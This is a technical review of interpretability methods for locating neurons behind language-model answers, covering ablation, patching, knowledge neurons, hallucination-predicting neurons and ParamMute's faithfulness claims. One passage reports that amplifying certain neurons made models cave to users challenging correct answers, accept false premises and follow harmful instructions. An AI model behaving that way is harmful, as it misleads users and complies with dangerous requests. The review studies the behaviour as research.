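Setting the top 1,000 early query neurons to zero for each sentence lowered the correct answer's probability by about 95% in both models, compared with about 1% for 1,000 random neurons. When the researchers read the neurons' output vectors as predictions, most of these query neurons had no obvious link to the answer, while value neurons usually had one. One value neuron in GPT2-large promoted "Chile", "Nicaragua", "Finland" and other countries. A researcher who measured only direct contribution would therefore find the neurons that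 promote the country's name but miss many of the others needed to produce the answer.

### Neurons that change confidence

Some neurons in the last layer have long output vectors but hardly change which token the model prefers. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) explains how these **entropy neurons** work. They write in directions that the output vocabulary matrix maps to nearly zero, so they add almost nothing directly to any token's score. But they make the running vector longer, and the final LayerNorm divides by its size, so all the scores shrink.

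If three tokens have scores of 4, 2 and 1, their probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Halving the scores changes the probabilities to 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. The ranking stays the same, but the probabilities are more evenly spread.

The researchers tested this explanation by setting single neurons to their average value, once with the LayerNorm scale free to change and once with it frozen. Freezing the scale made no significant difference to the effect of this change for 100 random neurons in GPT-2 Small. For the six entropy neurons they selected, freezing the scale removed much of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. They found similar neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

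One entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small became much more active when a passage of 100 tokens appeared a second time in the prompt. The model can predict repeated text by copying it, which makes its predictions very confident. The neuron responds to this copying by reducing confidence, which hedges against confident mistakes. Holding the neuron's activation at its earlier average lowered the entropy of the predictions by up to 70%.

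Stolfo and colleagues also describe **token frequency neurons**, which raise or lower each token's score in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. One in Pythia 410M promotes rare tokens and suppresses common ones. If the correct answer is a rare name, this neuron will seem to contribute to it on any question, including questions whose answers the model hasn't learned.

Directions to which the output matrix gives little weight also matter for how a model uses the prompt. In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) took the 5% of directions with the least effect on token scores and shuffled that part of the running vector between positions in layers 20 to 23. In Qwen3-8B, the share of conflicting passages on which the model favoured the passage's answer fell from 88% to 22%, while accuracy on factual questions without a passage barely changed. In Llama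 3.1 8B, the share fell less, from 83% to 65%. Measuring contributions through the output matrix would miss most of this effect.

### How far a layer shifts the prediction

Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, measure a whole feed-forward layer instead of single neurons. Their **Parametric Knowledge Score** is meant to show how much stored knowledge the layer adds while a model answers from a retrieved document:

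1. Convert the running vector just before the layer's output into probabilities over the vocabulary.
2. Do the same just after adding the output.
3. Compute the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, which is zero if they are identical and grows as they move apart.
4. Average over the tokens of the response.

The score doesn't depend on which way the prediction moves. Suppose the model is evenly split between "Taiwan", from an edited passage, and "Germany", from its weights. If the layer moves the probabilities to 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.10, whichever answer gains. So a layer that helps the model follow the passage can score as highly as one that overrides it.

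In Llama2-7B-chat, later layers had higher scores on responses that contradicted the document or went beyond it. Sun and colleagues built a detector that combines these layers' scores with a measure of how well attention heads use the document. On the RAGTruth dataset, the better version of the detector ranked a flawed response above a sound one about 75% of the time, compared with 73% for the best of the other methods. These figures support the combination as a detector but provide little evidence about whether the feed-forward part measures stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues call the scores "intuitive proxies".

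Sun and colleagues found that the scores were lower when the model already knew the true answer than when it didn't and produced a false one. This fits poorly with the score's name, since a measure of successful recall would presumably be higher when the model had something to recall. They take the result as a sign that the layers add too much parametric knowledge during hallucination.

Yeh, Li and Mallick (2025) object in *LUMINA* that earlier work tied such scores to hallucination without checking that the scores reflect the use of knowledge. They propose tests that any valid score should pass, such as being higher when the model answers without a document than with one. Their own score, which depends on how late in the network the final prediction emerges, passed in all four models they tried. However, with more than 65,000 tokens, even a small difference would be enough to pass.

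*Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) provides some direct support for the Parametric Knowledge Score. It reports that the score rose when researchers added information from documents to the weights of a small Qwen2.5 model. This shows that the score can respond to newly stored information, but not that a high score in an unmodified model comes from recall. *LLM Microscope* (2025) starts from the expectation that using more parametric knowledge goes with more confidence in the answer, so researchers have linked the same score to both hallucination and confidence.

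### Small circuits of neurons

Newer gradient methods can identify a small set of neurons behind a specific choice. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between verb forms, such as "has" and "have" after "The secretaries near the cars". They ranked neurons by a version of activation times gradient called RelP, which freezes the attention weights, the LayerNorm scale and the sigmoid inside SiLU at their current values before computing the gradient. RelP also halves the gradient where the gate and up values multiply, because both depend on the input, whose contribution would otherwise be counted twice.

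When Arora and colleagues set all but about 200 neurons to their average values, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the correct verb form. RelP did better with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten. The researchers needed about 100 times as many units when they measured contributions at the entries of the layer's output instead of at the neurons' products.

The 200 neurons are about 0.04% of the model's 458,752 feed-forward neurons. The others were kept at their averages, not switched off, so the result shows only that few neurons carry the difference between singular and plural in these sentences. The model may still need many more than 200 to write them.

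They also asked the instruction-tuned version for the capital of the state containing Dallas. RelP selected 257 neurons, and the researchers picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. Across 50 such questions, scaling a single "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. This neuron affects the answer when its activation is negative, so a count of positive products would record it as inactive.

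Arora and colleagues manually excluded 12 neurons because they appeared in the circuits for every dataset and at many positions. Like the option-letter neurons in Llama-2-7B, these neurons scored highly without providing information about the particular question.

### Neurons that predict hallucination

In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues selected neurons whose activity predicts a wrong answer. They sampled ten responses per trivia question and kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong. For every neuron, they divided the magnitude of its output by the magnitude of the layer's full output and averaged this ratio over the answer tokens. They then trained a linear classifier to predict wrong answers from these averages, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero, and kept the neurons with positive weights.

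The table shows the classifier's accuracy, in percent, and that of a classifier trained on the same number of random neurons. Guessing would score about 50% on the trivia questions. The invented questions are about things that don't exist, such as a made-up medicine.

| Model | Trivia, chosen | Trivia, random | Invented, chosen | Invented, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 78.4 | 61.7 | 91.1 | 80.9 |
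| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 81.0 | 61.1 | 86.6 | 57.4 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 76.9 | 62.0 | 71.9 | 56.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 83.6 | 65.2 | 95.9 | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70.1 | 56.1 | 43.1 | 50.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7 | 68.4 | 96.7 | 69.6 |

The classifier for Llama-3.1-8B used only about nine neurons and failed on the invented questions. In the other models, the chosen neurons clearly carried more information than random ones. But random neurons are a weak baseline, and the model's own output probabilities might predict errors just as well.

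The selection also doesn't depend on which direction a neuron pushes, so these neurons need not favour any particular wrong answer. When Gao and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors between 0 and 3, larger factors generally made the models more compliant, although some models became less compliant at certain factors. The models more often accepted false premises, adopted false claims from passages in the prompt, gave in when users challenged correct answers, and followed harmful instructions. Stronger activity in these neurons thus made the models rely more on the prompt, even when it contradicted what they had learned in training.

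## Testing by intervention whether the activity matters

A contribution score estimates how an answer would change if a neuron's activation were different. An intervention changes the activation and runs the model again, so it tests most directly whether a difference in activity affects the answer. The result still depends on the replacement value, the neurons used for comparison, and how later layers process the change.

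### Choosing on one dataset and testing on another

A sound test has four steps:

1. Choose neurons or layers on one set of texts, by their activity or their contribution.
2. Fix that choice, and change the activations on a different set of texts.
3. Measure the behaviour that should change, and some unrelated behaviours that shouldn't.
4. Repeat with comparison neurons.

The second set of texts guards against neurons that matched the first set only by chance.

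In *Interpreting Narrative Mechanisms in Language Models*, Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used this design to look for neurons involved in storytelling. They had a language model rate thousands of short passages for how story-like they were, then looked for neurons whose activation rose with the rating. They found 4,157 in Llama 3.1 8B, or 0.9% of the total. They then removed these neurons while Llama read 394 other passages, which people had rated. Removing the neurons worsened Llama's predictions more on passages rated as more story-like, with a correlation of 0.65. When they instead removed ten random sets of the same size, the average correlation was 0.01.

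Selecting neurons by activity can therefore find ones that matter. But Liu and colleagues drew their random neurons from all layers, so part of the contrast may be due to the chosen neurons' layers. Stories also differ from other prose in tense, pronouns and punctuation, and the neurons may respond to those features.

Testing whether activity matters requires an intervention. *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (2026) ranks units inside attention heads both by how well their activations separate two kinds of question and by the effect of removing them. The two rankings can differ, since only the second involves changing the model.

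### What to put in place of the activation

Researchers use four main kinds of replacement:

| Intervention | New value | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Zero | May be far from any value the neuron normally takes |
| Mean ablation | The neuron's average over a reference set | May also be a value the neuron never takes |
| Scaling | The original value times a factor | Does nothing to a neuron that is already at zero |
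| Patching, or resampling | The neuron's value on another input | Brings in information from that input |

The value used to replace a neuron's activity can reverse the conclusion. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked Qwen3-0.6B to choose a country's capital from two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut the model's preference for the right letter by 27%, while setting 12 random neurons to zero had no effect. But when Yavuz gave the selected neurons the values they had on other capital questions, the preference didn't change.

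The reason is that these neurons hardly varied. Their activations typically had a size of 2.53 and deviated from their average by only 0.12, so setting one to zero moves it about 20 times as far as it normally moves. The later layers were trained with a running vector that always includes this contribution, and zeroing gives them a vector that no text would produce. The neurons matter for answering these questions, but there is no sign that they carry information about Paris.

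Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, separate two kinds of harm: the loss of the neuron's information, and the noise from pushing the running vector outside its usual range. They replaced a random half of the attention units in Mistral 7B and measured how often the model predicted the next token correctly:

| Replacement | Correct next token (%) |
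|---|---|
| None | 60.1 |
| Each unit's most common value | 51.3 |
| Mean | 49.7 |
| Zero | 48.0 |
| Values from random or generated text | 17.9–27.0 |

Most attention units vary around zero, so zero is a fairly natural value for them. Feed-forward neurons often don't, so there is reason to expect a larger gap for them. The last row shows that patching can insert values that are realistic in one text but badly wrong in another. Means can also be unrealistic, since a neuron that is near 0 on half of all texts and near 4 on the rest never takes its mean value of 2.

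In a SiLU or GELU model, setting a neuron to zero may not switch it off. If its gate value on a token is −0.2, this raises the value. In a gated layer, the choice of value to replace also matters. A gate value fixed at its mean still multiplies an up value that changes with the text, so the neuron still carries information. Fixing the product of the two values prevents this.

*SEDATE* (Basu, Das and colleagues, 2026) scales down neurons that are active on aggressive text instead of zeroing them, to avoid an abrupt shift. The method also pushes the running vector towards that of harmless text at the same time, so we can't attribute the safer answers to the scaling alone.

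Patching is the best test of what neuron activity represents, because we can predict the particular wrong answer it should produce. Yavuz asked three small models for the killer of the main character's father in The Lion King. The answer is Scar. He then set 12 neurons to the values they had when the models were asked for the main character's name, and the models answered "Simba". Over a set of such two-step questions, patching made the answer begin with the intermediate name in 9 of 11 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 for Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 for Gemma-3-1B, while patching random neurons never did.

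Using values from an unrelated question also weakened the preference for the right answer, by roughly half as much, so part of the effect came from disruption alone.

### Controls and what each one removes

| Control | Alternative explanation it removes |
|---|---|
| The same number of random neurons, from the same layers | Changing any neurons there would have this effect |
| Neurons matched for magnitude | The effect comes from removing a lot of activity, whichever neurons supply it |
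| Neurons matched for overall damage | The model got worse at everything, and the target behaviour with it |
| Graded doses | The effect appears only in one extreme state |
| Values from a similar question | The neurons supply a constant that every question needs |

The random control is the most common and the weakest. The 12 neurons in the capitals experiment passed it easily, and their effects added up almost perfectly and carried over to reworded and new questions. Only the control that used values from other questions showed that nothing in the neurons was specific to the answer.

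One random set is also too few for comparison. Even if the chosen neurons were no different from randomly selected ones, they would have a larger effect than each of ten random sets one time in eleven. Reducing that chance to one in twenty takes at least 19 random sets.

Magnitude matching is essential when researchers select neurons by activity, because removing those neurons changes the running vector most. The control neurons should match the selected ones in output magnitude rather than activation size. Damage matching is stricter and rarer. Researchers add ordinary neurons to the control set until removing it harms the model's prediction of general text as much as removing the selected neurons does. Kong and colleagues did this to separate grammar from other abilities.

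An intervention can be graded by varying either the size of the change or the number of neurons changed. Yavuz varied the number, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12 neurons. On the Lion King question, the effect grew gradually as more neurons were patched. The smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, seven in Gemma-3-1B and eight in Llama-3.2-1B. A smooth curve like this is better evidence than a single collapse when all the neurons are set to zero.

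### Knowledge neurons in BERT

Dai and colleagues applied these ideas to facts and included a direct comparison with raw activity. They used BERT-base, which has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, and 27,738 facts. Each kind of fact had about nine differently worded prompts with the answer left blank. They ranked neurons by integrated gradients for each prompt, then kept only those that ranked highly for most wordings, to filter out neurons that respond to grammar or to particular words.

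As a baseline, they ran the same procedure with each neuron's activation value as its score.

| | Chosen by contribution | Chosen by activation |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per fact | 4.13 | 3.96 |
| Shared by two facts of the same kind | 1.23 | 2.85 |
| Shared by two facts of different kinds | 0.09 | 1.92 |
| Right answer's probability, neurons set to zero | −29.0% | −1.5% |
| Right answer's probability, neurons doubled | +31.2% | −1.3% |
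| Mean activation, texts with subject and answer | 0.485 | 2.472 |
| Mean activation, texts with the subject only | 0.019 | 2.312 |
| Mean activation, random texts | −0.018 | 2.244 |

The most active neurons were nearly as active on random text as on text about the fact. About half of them were the same for two unrelated facts, and removing them made almost no difference. This is strong evidence that high activation shouldn't be treated as a sign that a model is retrieving something. The neurons chosen by contribution had far lower activations, but those activations depended on the text.

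The 29% drop is less impressive than it looks. Integrated gradients already estimates the effect of zeroing each neuron, so the suppression test largely repeats the measurement used to select the neurons. The drop is also relative, so an answer whose probability falls from 0.60 to 0.43 may still rank first.

Dai and colleagues took the 20 neurons that recurred most often for facts about places of birth and set their output vectors to zero. Perplexity rose by 107% on those facts and by 1% on other facts. When they repeated the test for three other kinds of fact, perplexity rose by 37% to 141% on the targeted facts and by 4% to 10% on others. They also tried to overwrite facts by editing the output vectors of about four neurons. The new answer became the model's top prediction in 34.4% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons.

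### The same search finds grammar

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, ran the same search on grammar. In BERT, they found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those". Setting the plural neuron to zero lowered the probability of plural words they had not used to select it, such as "both" and "several", and raised the probability of most singular words.

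It also lowered the probability of "scattered", which usually comes before a plural noun but doesn't have to, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neuron tracks which words tend to occur together rather than the grammatical rule. Suppressing such neurons also had a limited effect, overturning at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical word.

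Niu and colleagues also object that edits can fail to carry over to paraphrases. They tested ROME, a method that rewrites the down projection of one feed-forward layer to change the model's answer about a subject. After they edited GPT-2 XL to complete "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", it still described Ottawa as the capital of Canada when a sentence started with "Ottawa". After another edit, the model recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. They argue that feed-forward layers store "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge.

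The grammar result shows that a neuron can pass this kind of test without storing facts, though some neurons may still carry facts while others carry grammar. The failed paraphrases are evidence against the claim that an edit changes a model's knowledge of Canada. But the model may have learned the link from Canada to Ottawa separately from the link from Ottawa to Canada. Editing the first link would then leave the second in place, even if the first was stored in the edited neurons.

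Whether to call such one-way links "knowledge" is partly a matter of definition. They still count as parametric knowledge because the model supplies them from its weights, so the objection is less damaging to research on where answers come from. But this also means that "parametric" activity can reflect ordinary word patterns.

### Where a fact seems to be and where an edit works

Editing has another weakness as evidence. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues located 652 facts in GPT-J with causal tracing. This method adds noise to the subject of a prompt so that the model no longer gives the correct answer, then restores the original feed-forward outputs a few layers at a time. The layers whose restoration brings the answer back seem to carry the fact. The researchers then edited each fact with ROME at nine different layers.

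The choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well an edit worked, and the tracing result for only 1.6%. Together they accounted for 94.8%. At layer 6, which ROME normally edits, facts with stronger tracing results were slightly harder to change.

ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible change, on average, at every tested layer except the last. Much of the 94.7% may therefore reflect the failure at the last layer, with little variation left for tracing to explain. But tracing also explained little for other editing methods and goals, including erasing a fact, where one would most expect location to matter. In all these cases, it added at most 3.2 percentage points to the variation explained.

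Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information from several others, so tracing and editing test different things. Similarly, amplifying a neuron enough can put an answer into the running vector even if the model never uses that neuron to recall the answer. Suppressing the neuron gives better evidence of whether the model uses it, because suppression can only remove what was already there, provided the new value is within the neuron's normal range.

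### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

The most direct challenge to knowledge neurons is *Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026), which applied Dai and colleagues' attribution method to the last feed-forward layer of GPT-2 Small. Eight neurons each ranked in the top 20 for at least 16 of the 20 factual prompts. Setting each prompt's top 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points. Balogh concludes that these neurons steer the prediction towards or away from common words, while the fact itself arrives through attention.

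This covers one layer of one small model. Taking the top 20 neurons for each prompt is also a much looser criterion than keeping the four or so that recur across wordings. The rise in probability is odd, because removing a single neuron with a high positive score should lower the answer's probability. Either the neurons interact strongly or the ranking included negative effects. Balogh leaves open whether the neurons in BERT store facts.

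Carefully selected neurons can evidently have specific effects, though the top neurons in a raw ranking often don't. In Llama-2-7B, the neurons that Chen, Dejl and Toni selected for a school subject affected answers on that subject several times as much as answers to other questions. In a model that handles images and text, *Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) reports that suppressing the selected neurons removed the target knowledge and kept other knowledge better than earlier selection methods did.

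*Context Copying Modulation* (2025) comes closer to measuring the source of an answer. It sets entropy neurons to their average values and counts how often the model switches between the answer in the prompt and the one from its weights. This significantly changed which source the model used. Since these neurons regulate confidence, a neuron can evidently influence whether the model uses the prompt or its weights without storing either answer.

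### Amplifying language neurons

Tang and colleagues selected neurons by how often they are active in each language, and found that zeroing the neurons selected for one language mainly harms the model's performance in that language. Amplifying the neurons tests whether extra activity improves performance.

Rahmanisa and colleagues held the activation of such neurons at the highest average it had reached on any sentence in the target language. They gave three small models incomplete factual sentences in Indonesian and checked whether the answer in the target language became more likely relative to the Indonesian one. It did in about 90% of cases on average.

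Setting the same neurons to zero, which should have had the opposite effect, also moved the answer towards the target language in about 41% of cases. For English, the figure was between 84% and 100%. These rates may be high partly because the score counts any shift, however small. Zero may also be higher than these neurons' normal values on Indonesian text, in which case setting them to zero would mildly amplify them instead of suppressing them. When the researchers used a low percentile of each neuron's values instead of zero, the average fell to between 10% and 18%.

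Amplification did little for accuracy. The table gives the range of average changes, in percentage points, over six models.

| Test | Neurons of the question's language | Neurons of other languages |
|---|---|---|
| Include-lite (factual knowledge) | +0.2 to +1.0 | −1.0 to +0.5 |
| XWinograd (pronouns) | −0.8 to +1.3 | −7.2 to −3.4 |
| XCOPA (common sense) | −0.4 to +0.1 | −6.0 to −1.4 |

Amplifying a language's own neurons improved results by up to 10% in some languages, but it doesn't generally increase the knowledge a model shows when answering in that language. Amplifying another language's neurons usually made results worse, with the least harm to factual knowledge.

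Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025), in *Language Arithmetics*, compared two ways of amplifying a language's neurons. They asked Llama 3.1 8B six simple questions in 21 languages and tried to make it answer in a different language. Replacing each neuron's value with its average for the target language worked in 32.8% of cases, and adding that average to the current value worked in 43.3%. Adding probably disturbs the model less, because it keeps the variation between tokens. Also switching off the neurons of the question's language raised success to 55.4%.

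These figures are for the top 5% of neurons. With the top 1%, adding alone worked in 30.5% of cases, so the effect grew with the number of neurons changed. The effect was weaker for languages that are probably rare in the training data. On translation and reading tasks, Gurgurov and colleagues found modest gains or no change.

### When later layers compensate

An intervention can also fail because the rest of the model compensates for it. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) replaced the output of one attention layer in a 7-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. A later attention layer then contributed more to the answer, and late feed-forward layers, which had been lowering the answer's score, lowered it less. The model had never been trained with parts switched off, so it is not obvious why training would produce this compensation.

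Researchers measure compensation by comparing a component's direct contribution with the total effect of removing it. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, did this for single attention heads. If a head adds 0.5 to the score of the right token, but removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the model has made up the other 0.3. They found compensation in several model families. It was usually partial, varied a lot between tokens, and sometimes exceeded the head's original contribution.

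Perhaps 30% of it came from the final LayerNorm. Removing a component usually makes the running vector shorter, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges every remaining score. With *S* and *S′* for the divisor before and after, and *D* for the contribution of a head that now adds nothing, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) · score − (S/S′) · D

If the right answer has a score of 20, a component contributes 0.3 to it, and removing that component shrinks the divisor by 2%, then S/S′ is about 1.02. The score changes by 0.40 − 0.31, or about +0.09, so it rises even though the removed component supported the right answer. Zeroing is especially prone to this because it can shorten the vector more than a realistic replacement does.

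Rushing and Nanda also traced some of the compensation to small sets of feed-forward neurons, which differed between prompts. These neurons normally cancel part of an earlier component's output, and stop when there is nothing to cancel.

Most of this evidence comes from removing attention, so it doesn't show how often later layers compensate for the loss of a few feed-forward neurons. To test for this, one can remove the neurons while holding the later layers' outputs and the LayerNorm divisor at their original values, which leaves only the direct effect. One can also remove the suspected backup together with the original neurons.

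Redundancy among neurons causes a similar problem even when later layers don't react to the intervention. Where patching all 12 of Yavuz's neurons changed the model's preferred answer, two non-overlapping subsets could each change it on their own in 3 of 10 cases for Qwen3-1.7B, 7 of 10 for Llama-3.2-1B and 7 of 8 for Gemma-3-1B.

### What success and failure each permit

If suppressing some neurons lowers accuracy on new factual questions, but suppressing matched control neurons does not, and unrelated abilities remain intact, we can conclude that the model's answers to such questions depend on the values of those neurons. To conclude that the neurons serve recall in particular, we also need to test the same questions with the answer in the prompt. If accuracy falls just as much, the neurons help with answering in general.

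Even a selective effect doesn't show that the neurons store the facts. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) points out that a strong causal effect may instead reveal an important step in a distributed process. Success with four neurons, or even four thousand, also doesn't validate the activation ratio of a whole layer. *ParamMute*, by Huang and colleagues, suppresses entire layers, which comes closer to testing that ratio but also removes everything else those layers do.

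An intervention that doesn't change the model's answers is weaker evidence than one that does. If zeroing the neurons has no effect, they may be irrelevant, or other parts of the model may have compensated for their loss. If replacing their activations with values from other questions has no effect, the neurons carry little information that distinguishes those questions, though the model may still need them. One can conclude that the answers don't depend on these neurons only after trying larger interventions, removing neurons jointly, and checking whether later layers compensate. Even then, the test has limited precision. If none of 100 answers changes, the true rate of change could still be about 3%.

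If amplifying neurons doesn't help, that is even weaker evidence that they don't matter. Increasing activity in language neurons rarely improved answers, but removing their activity did clear damage, so a model can depend on neurons without benefiting from extra activity in them.

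## Assessing a claim that high activity shows an answer from memory

To build ParamMute, Huang and colleagues measured activation ratios in every layer of a model for two groups of answers, then suppressed the layers where the groups differed most. They concluded that high activity in those layers shows that the model is answering from memory instead of from the text it was given. Their experiments give good reason to think that these layers affect which answer the model gives, but much weaker evidence that memory is the reason.

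### The claim and an example

Huang and colleagues study retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system searches for a document and puts it in the model's prompt. They call an answer faithful if it agrees with the document and unfaithful if it contradicts it, so a faithful answer can be false. In an example on their project page, they give Llama 3 8B a made-up news item in which Joe Biden becomes the 45th US president in January 2017. Asked who the 45th president was, the ordinary model answers "Donald Trump", while ParamMute, a modified version of the same model, answers "Joe Biden".

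Huang and colleagues' explanation is that some deeper feed-forward layers become too active, add stored knowledge to the answer and override the passage. Their strongest claim is that memory in these layers is "not merely correlated with unfaithful generation, but actively responsible" for it. On their conference poster, they are more careful about the measurement and describe the activation ratio as a "proxy" for studying how stored knowledge affects answers.

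### How they labelled the answers

The comparison needs answers that agree with a passage and answers that don't. Earlier researchers mostly edited passages to contradict something the model knew. Huang and colleagues wanted the more realistic case of an accurate passage and a mistaken model, so they built a dataset called CoFaithfulQA from six existing question sets, including Natural Questions, TriviaQA and NewsQA. Each question came with a passage and a correct answer. They labelled the model's answers as follows:

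1. Ask Llama 3 8B Instruct the question five times, without the passage.
2. Keep the question if at least three of the five answers agree, and treat that answer as the model's belief.
3. Have GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus, two other language models, compare the belief with the passage.
4. Label the answer unfaithful if both find a conflict, and faithful otherwise.

About 32,500 of 52,700 questions passed the second step. People who checked 900 of the labels agreed with the two models about 90% of the time. The two groups add up to exactly the number of questions that passed the second step, so answers on which the two models disagreed apparently went into the faithful group. This would make a real difference between the groups look smaller, but it would not create a false one.

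The first step is a bigger problem because the model gave these answers without seeing any passage, so the faithful and unfaithful ones all came from memory. The labels show only whether the model's memory was right, so they can't be used to tell whether it relied on its memory or the passage.

### From ratios to eight layers

Huang and colleagues compared the two groups' average activation ratios in every layer, using the usual cut-off of zero. The ratios differed little in most layers. In layers 20 to 29 of the model's 32, the unfaithful group had the higher ratio, and a layer's ratio had a statistically significant positive correlation with the unfaithful label.

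They then ranked the layers by the size of the gap and kept the top eight. The models they released suppress layers 19 to 26. If the code counts from zero, these are the 20th to 27th layers, about 63% to 84% of the way through the network. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models at roughly 60% to 85% of the depth. This agreement makes a chance result in one model unlikely, but it can't rule out a problem with the labels, which would affect every model in the same way.

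The gap is probably very small. The scale on its plot ends at 0.6 and has no unit. If the scale shows fractions, 0.6 would mean a gap of 60 percentage points, which is hardly possible when gated SiLU models usually have about a third of their neurons active. If it shows percentage points, the largest gap is at most about 0.6 points, or 86 of the 14,336 neurons in a layer.

A small gap in the ratio between faithful and unfaithful answers can still be consistent. The correlations are plotted on a scale up to 0.4, and a correlation of 0.4 would mean the label accounts for 16% of the variation in the ratio. If the ratios in both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a random unfaithful answer would have a higher ratio than a random faithful one about 77% of the time. This would be useful for a detector, but much of the variation in the ratio could still have other causes.

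One of those causes is the uneven mix of question sets in the two groups. Among the answers that passed the consistency check, 70% of those from NewsQA, which is based on news articles, were unfaithful, compared with 12% of those from TriviaQA.

### Turning the layers down and up

Huang and colleagues next changed the layers' activity to see whether it affects the answers. They multiplied every activation value in the chosen layers by a factor λ:

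FF(x) = λ · (a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …)

At λ = 1 the model is unchanged, and at λ = 0 the eight layers add nothing to the running vector. The experiment measured the average negative log-likelihood of the answers in each group at λ = 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25. This loss is higher when the model assigns an answer a lower probability.

The loss on unfaithful answers rose steadily as λ fell, and raising λ to 1.25 lowered it. The plotted values lie between roughly 5.0 and 5.6. A rise across that whole range would cut a token's probability by about 45%, so the effect is real but moderate for an intervention that removes a quarter of the model's feed-forward layers. Because the loss changed steadily with λ, the result is good evidence that these layers help produce the unfaithful answers.

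For faithful answers, the paper's appendix contains two accounts that contradict each other:

| | Loss on faithful answers as λ falls | Explanation offered |
|---|---|---|
| First account | Falls | With less memory in the way, the model uses the passage better |
| Second account | Rises slightly | The layers contribute little when the model relies on the passage |

The two passages give conflicting descriptions of the same plot, so at least one of them must be wrong. If suppression raises the loss on unfaithful answers and lowers it on faithful ones, ordinary damage to the model is a poor explanation, because damage should raise the loss on both. If the loss rises in both groups, suppression may just make the model worse at everything, with a larger effect on unfaithful answers.

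Another problem is that the experiment tests the effect of activation magnitude, while the original finding was about the number of active neurons. Multiplying a layer's activation values by 0.25 doesn't change their signs, so the same neurons stay above zero and the layer's activation ratio stays the same. The ratio in later layers can change, because their input changes.

Full suppression is also a far larger change than the difference it is meant to explain, since it removes the contribution of all 14,336 neurons in each layer, while the two groups differ by at most 86 active neurons. To test the ratio itself, one could take unfaithful answers and push the gate values of a few dozen weakly active neurons per layer just below zero, until the ratio matches that of the faithful group. This would probably change very little, because neurons with gate values near zero contribute little whether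 or not they count as active.

### Recall with and without training

ParamMute combines suppression with fine-tuning. The training has two goals, with equal weight. One is to make the correct answer probable when the passage is in the prompt. The other is a penalty, where *y* is the correct answer, *q* the question, *c* the passage and γ a chosen margin:

max(0, γ − log P(y given q and c) + log P(y given q))

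The penalty is zero only if the passage raises the answer's log probability by at least γ. Suppose γ is 1 and the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 with the passage and 0.4 without. The passage then adds 0.22 to the log probability, so the penalty is 0.78. The penalty falls if the model gives the correct answer a higher probability with the passage or a lower probability without it.

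Huang and colleagues tested the result on the unfaithful group, this time with the passage in the prompt. **Context recall** measures how well the answers match the passage's answer, and **memory recall** measures how well they match the answer the model gave earlier without the passage. The scores below are averages over the six question sets.

| Layers suppressed | Fine-tuned | Context recall | Memory recall |
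|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 63.37 | 10.89 |
| Chosen eight | No | 68.57 | 6.32 |
| None | Yes | 69.47 | 7.01 |
| Chosen eight (ParamMute) | Yes | 69.54 | 6.18 |
| Random layers | Yes | 67.65 | 7.20 |
| Middle layers | Yes | 67.11 | 6.85 |
| Bottom layers | Yes | 62.29 | 7.15 |
| Attention instead of feed-forward | Yes | 68.35 | 6.81 |
| Whole blocks | Yes | 62.52 | 6.03 |

ParamMute improves context recall by 6.17 points over the unmodified model, but training without suppression improves it by 6.10. Suppression therefore adds 0.07 points to context recall, and it lowers memory recall by 0.83. On ConFiQA, a separate test with altered passages, ParamMute raises average context recall from 15.2 to 69.8. Supervised fine-tuning alone reaches about 67.1, so most of that gain doesn't depend on suppression either.

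The comparison with other layers is better evidence for the claim. Suppressing the chosen feed-forward layers during training lowered memory recall from 7.01 to 6.18, while suppressing random layers left it slightly higher, at 7.20. So the choice of layers matters, and ranking them by the activation gap evidently found a useful set.

Random layers are a weak control because they will usually include some early layers, and removing the bottom layers lowers context recall by about seven points. A fairer control would use other layers at a similar depth. A 32-layer model has only 25 groups of eight neighbouring layers, so one could suppress each group in turn and check whether memory recall falls most where the activation gap is largest.

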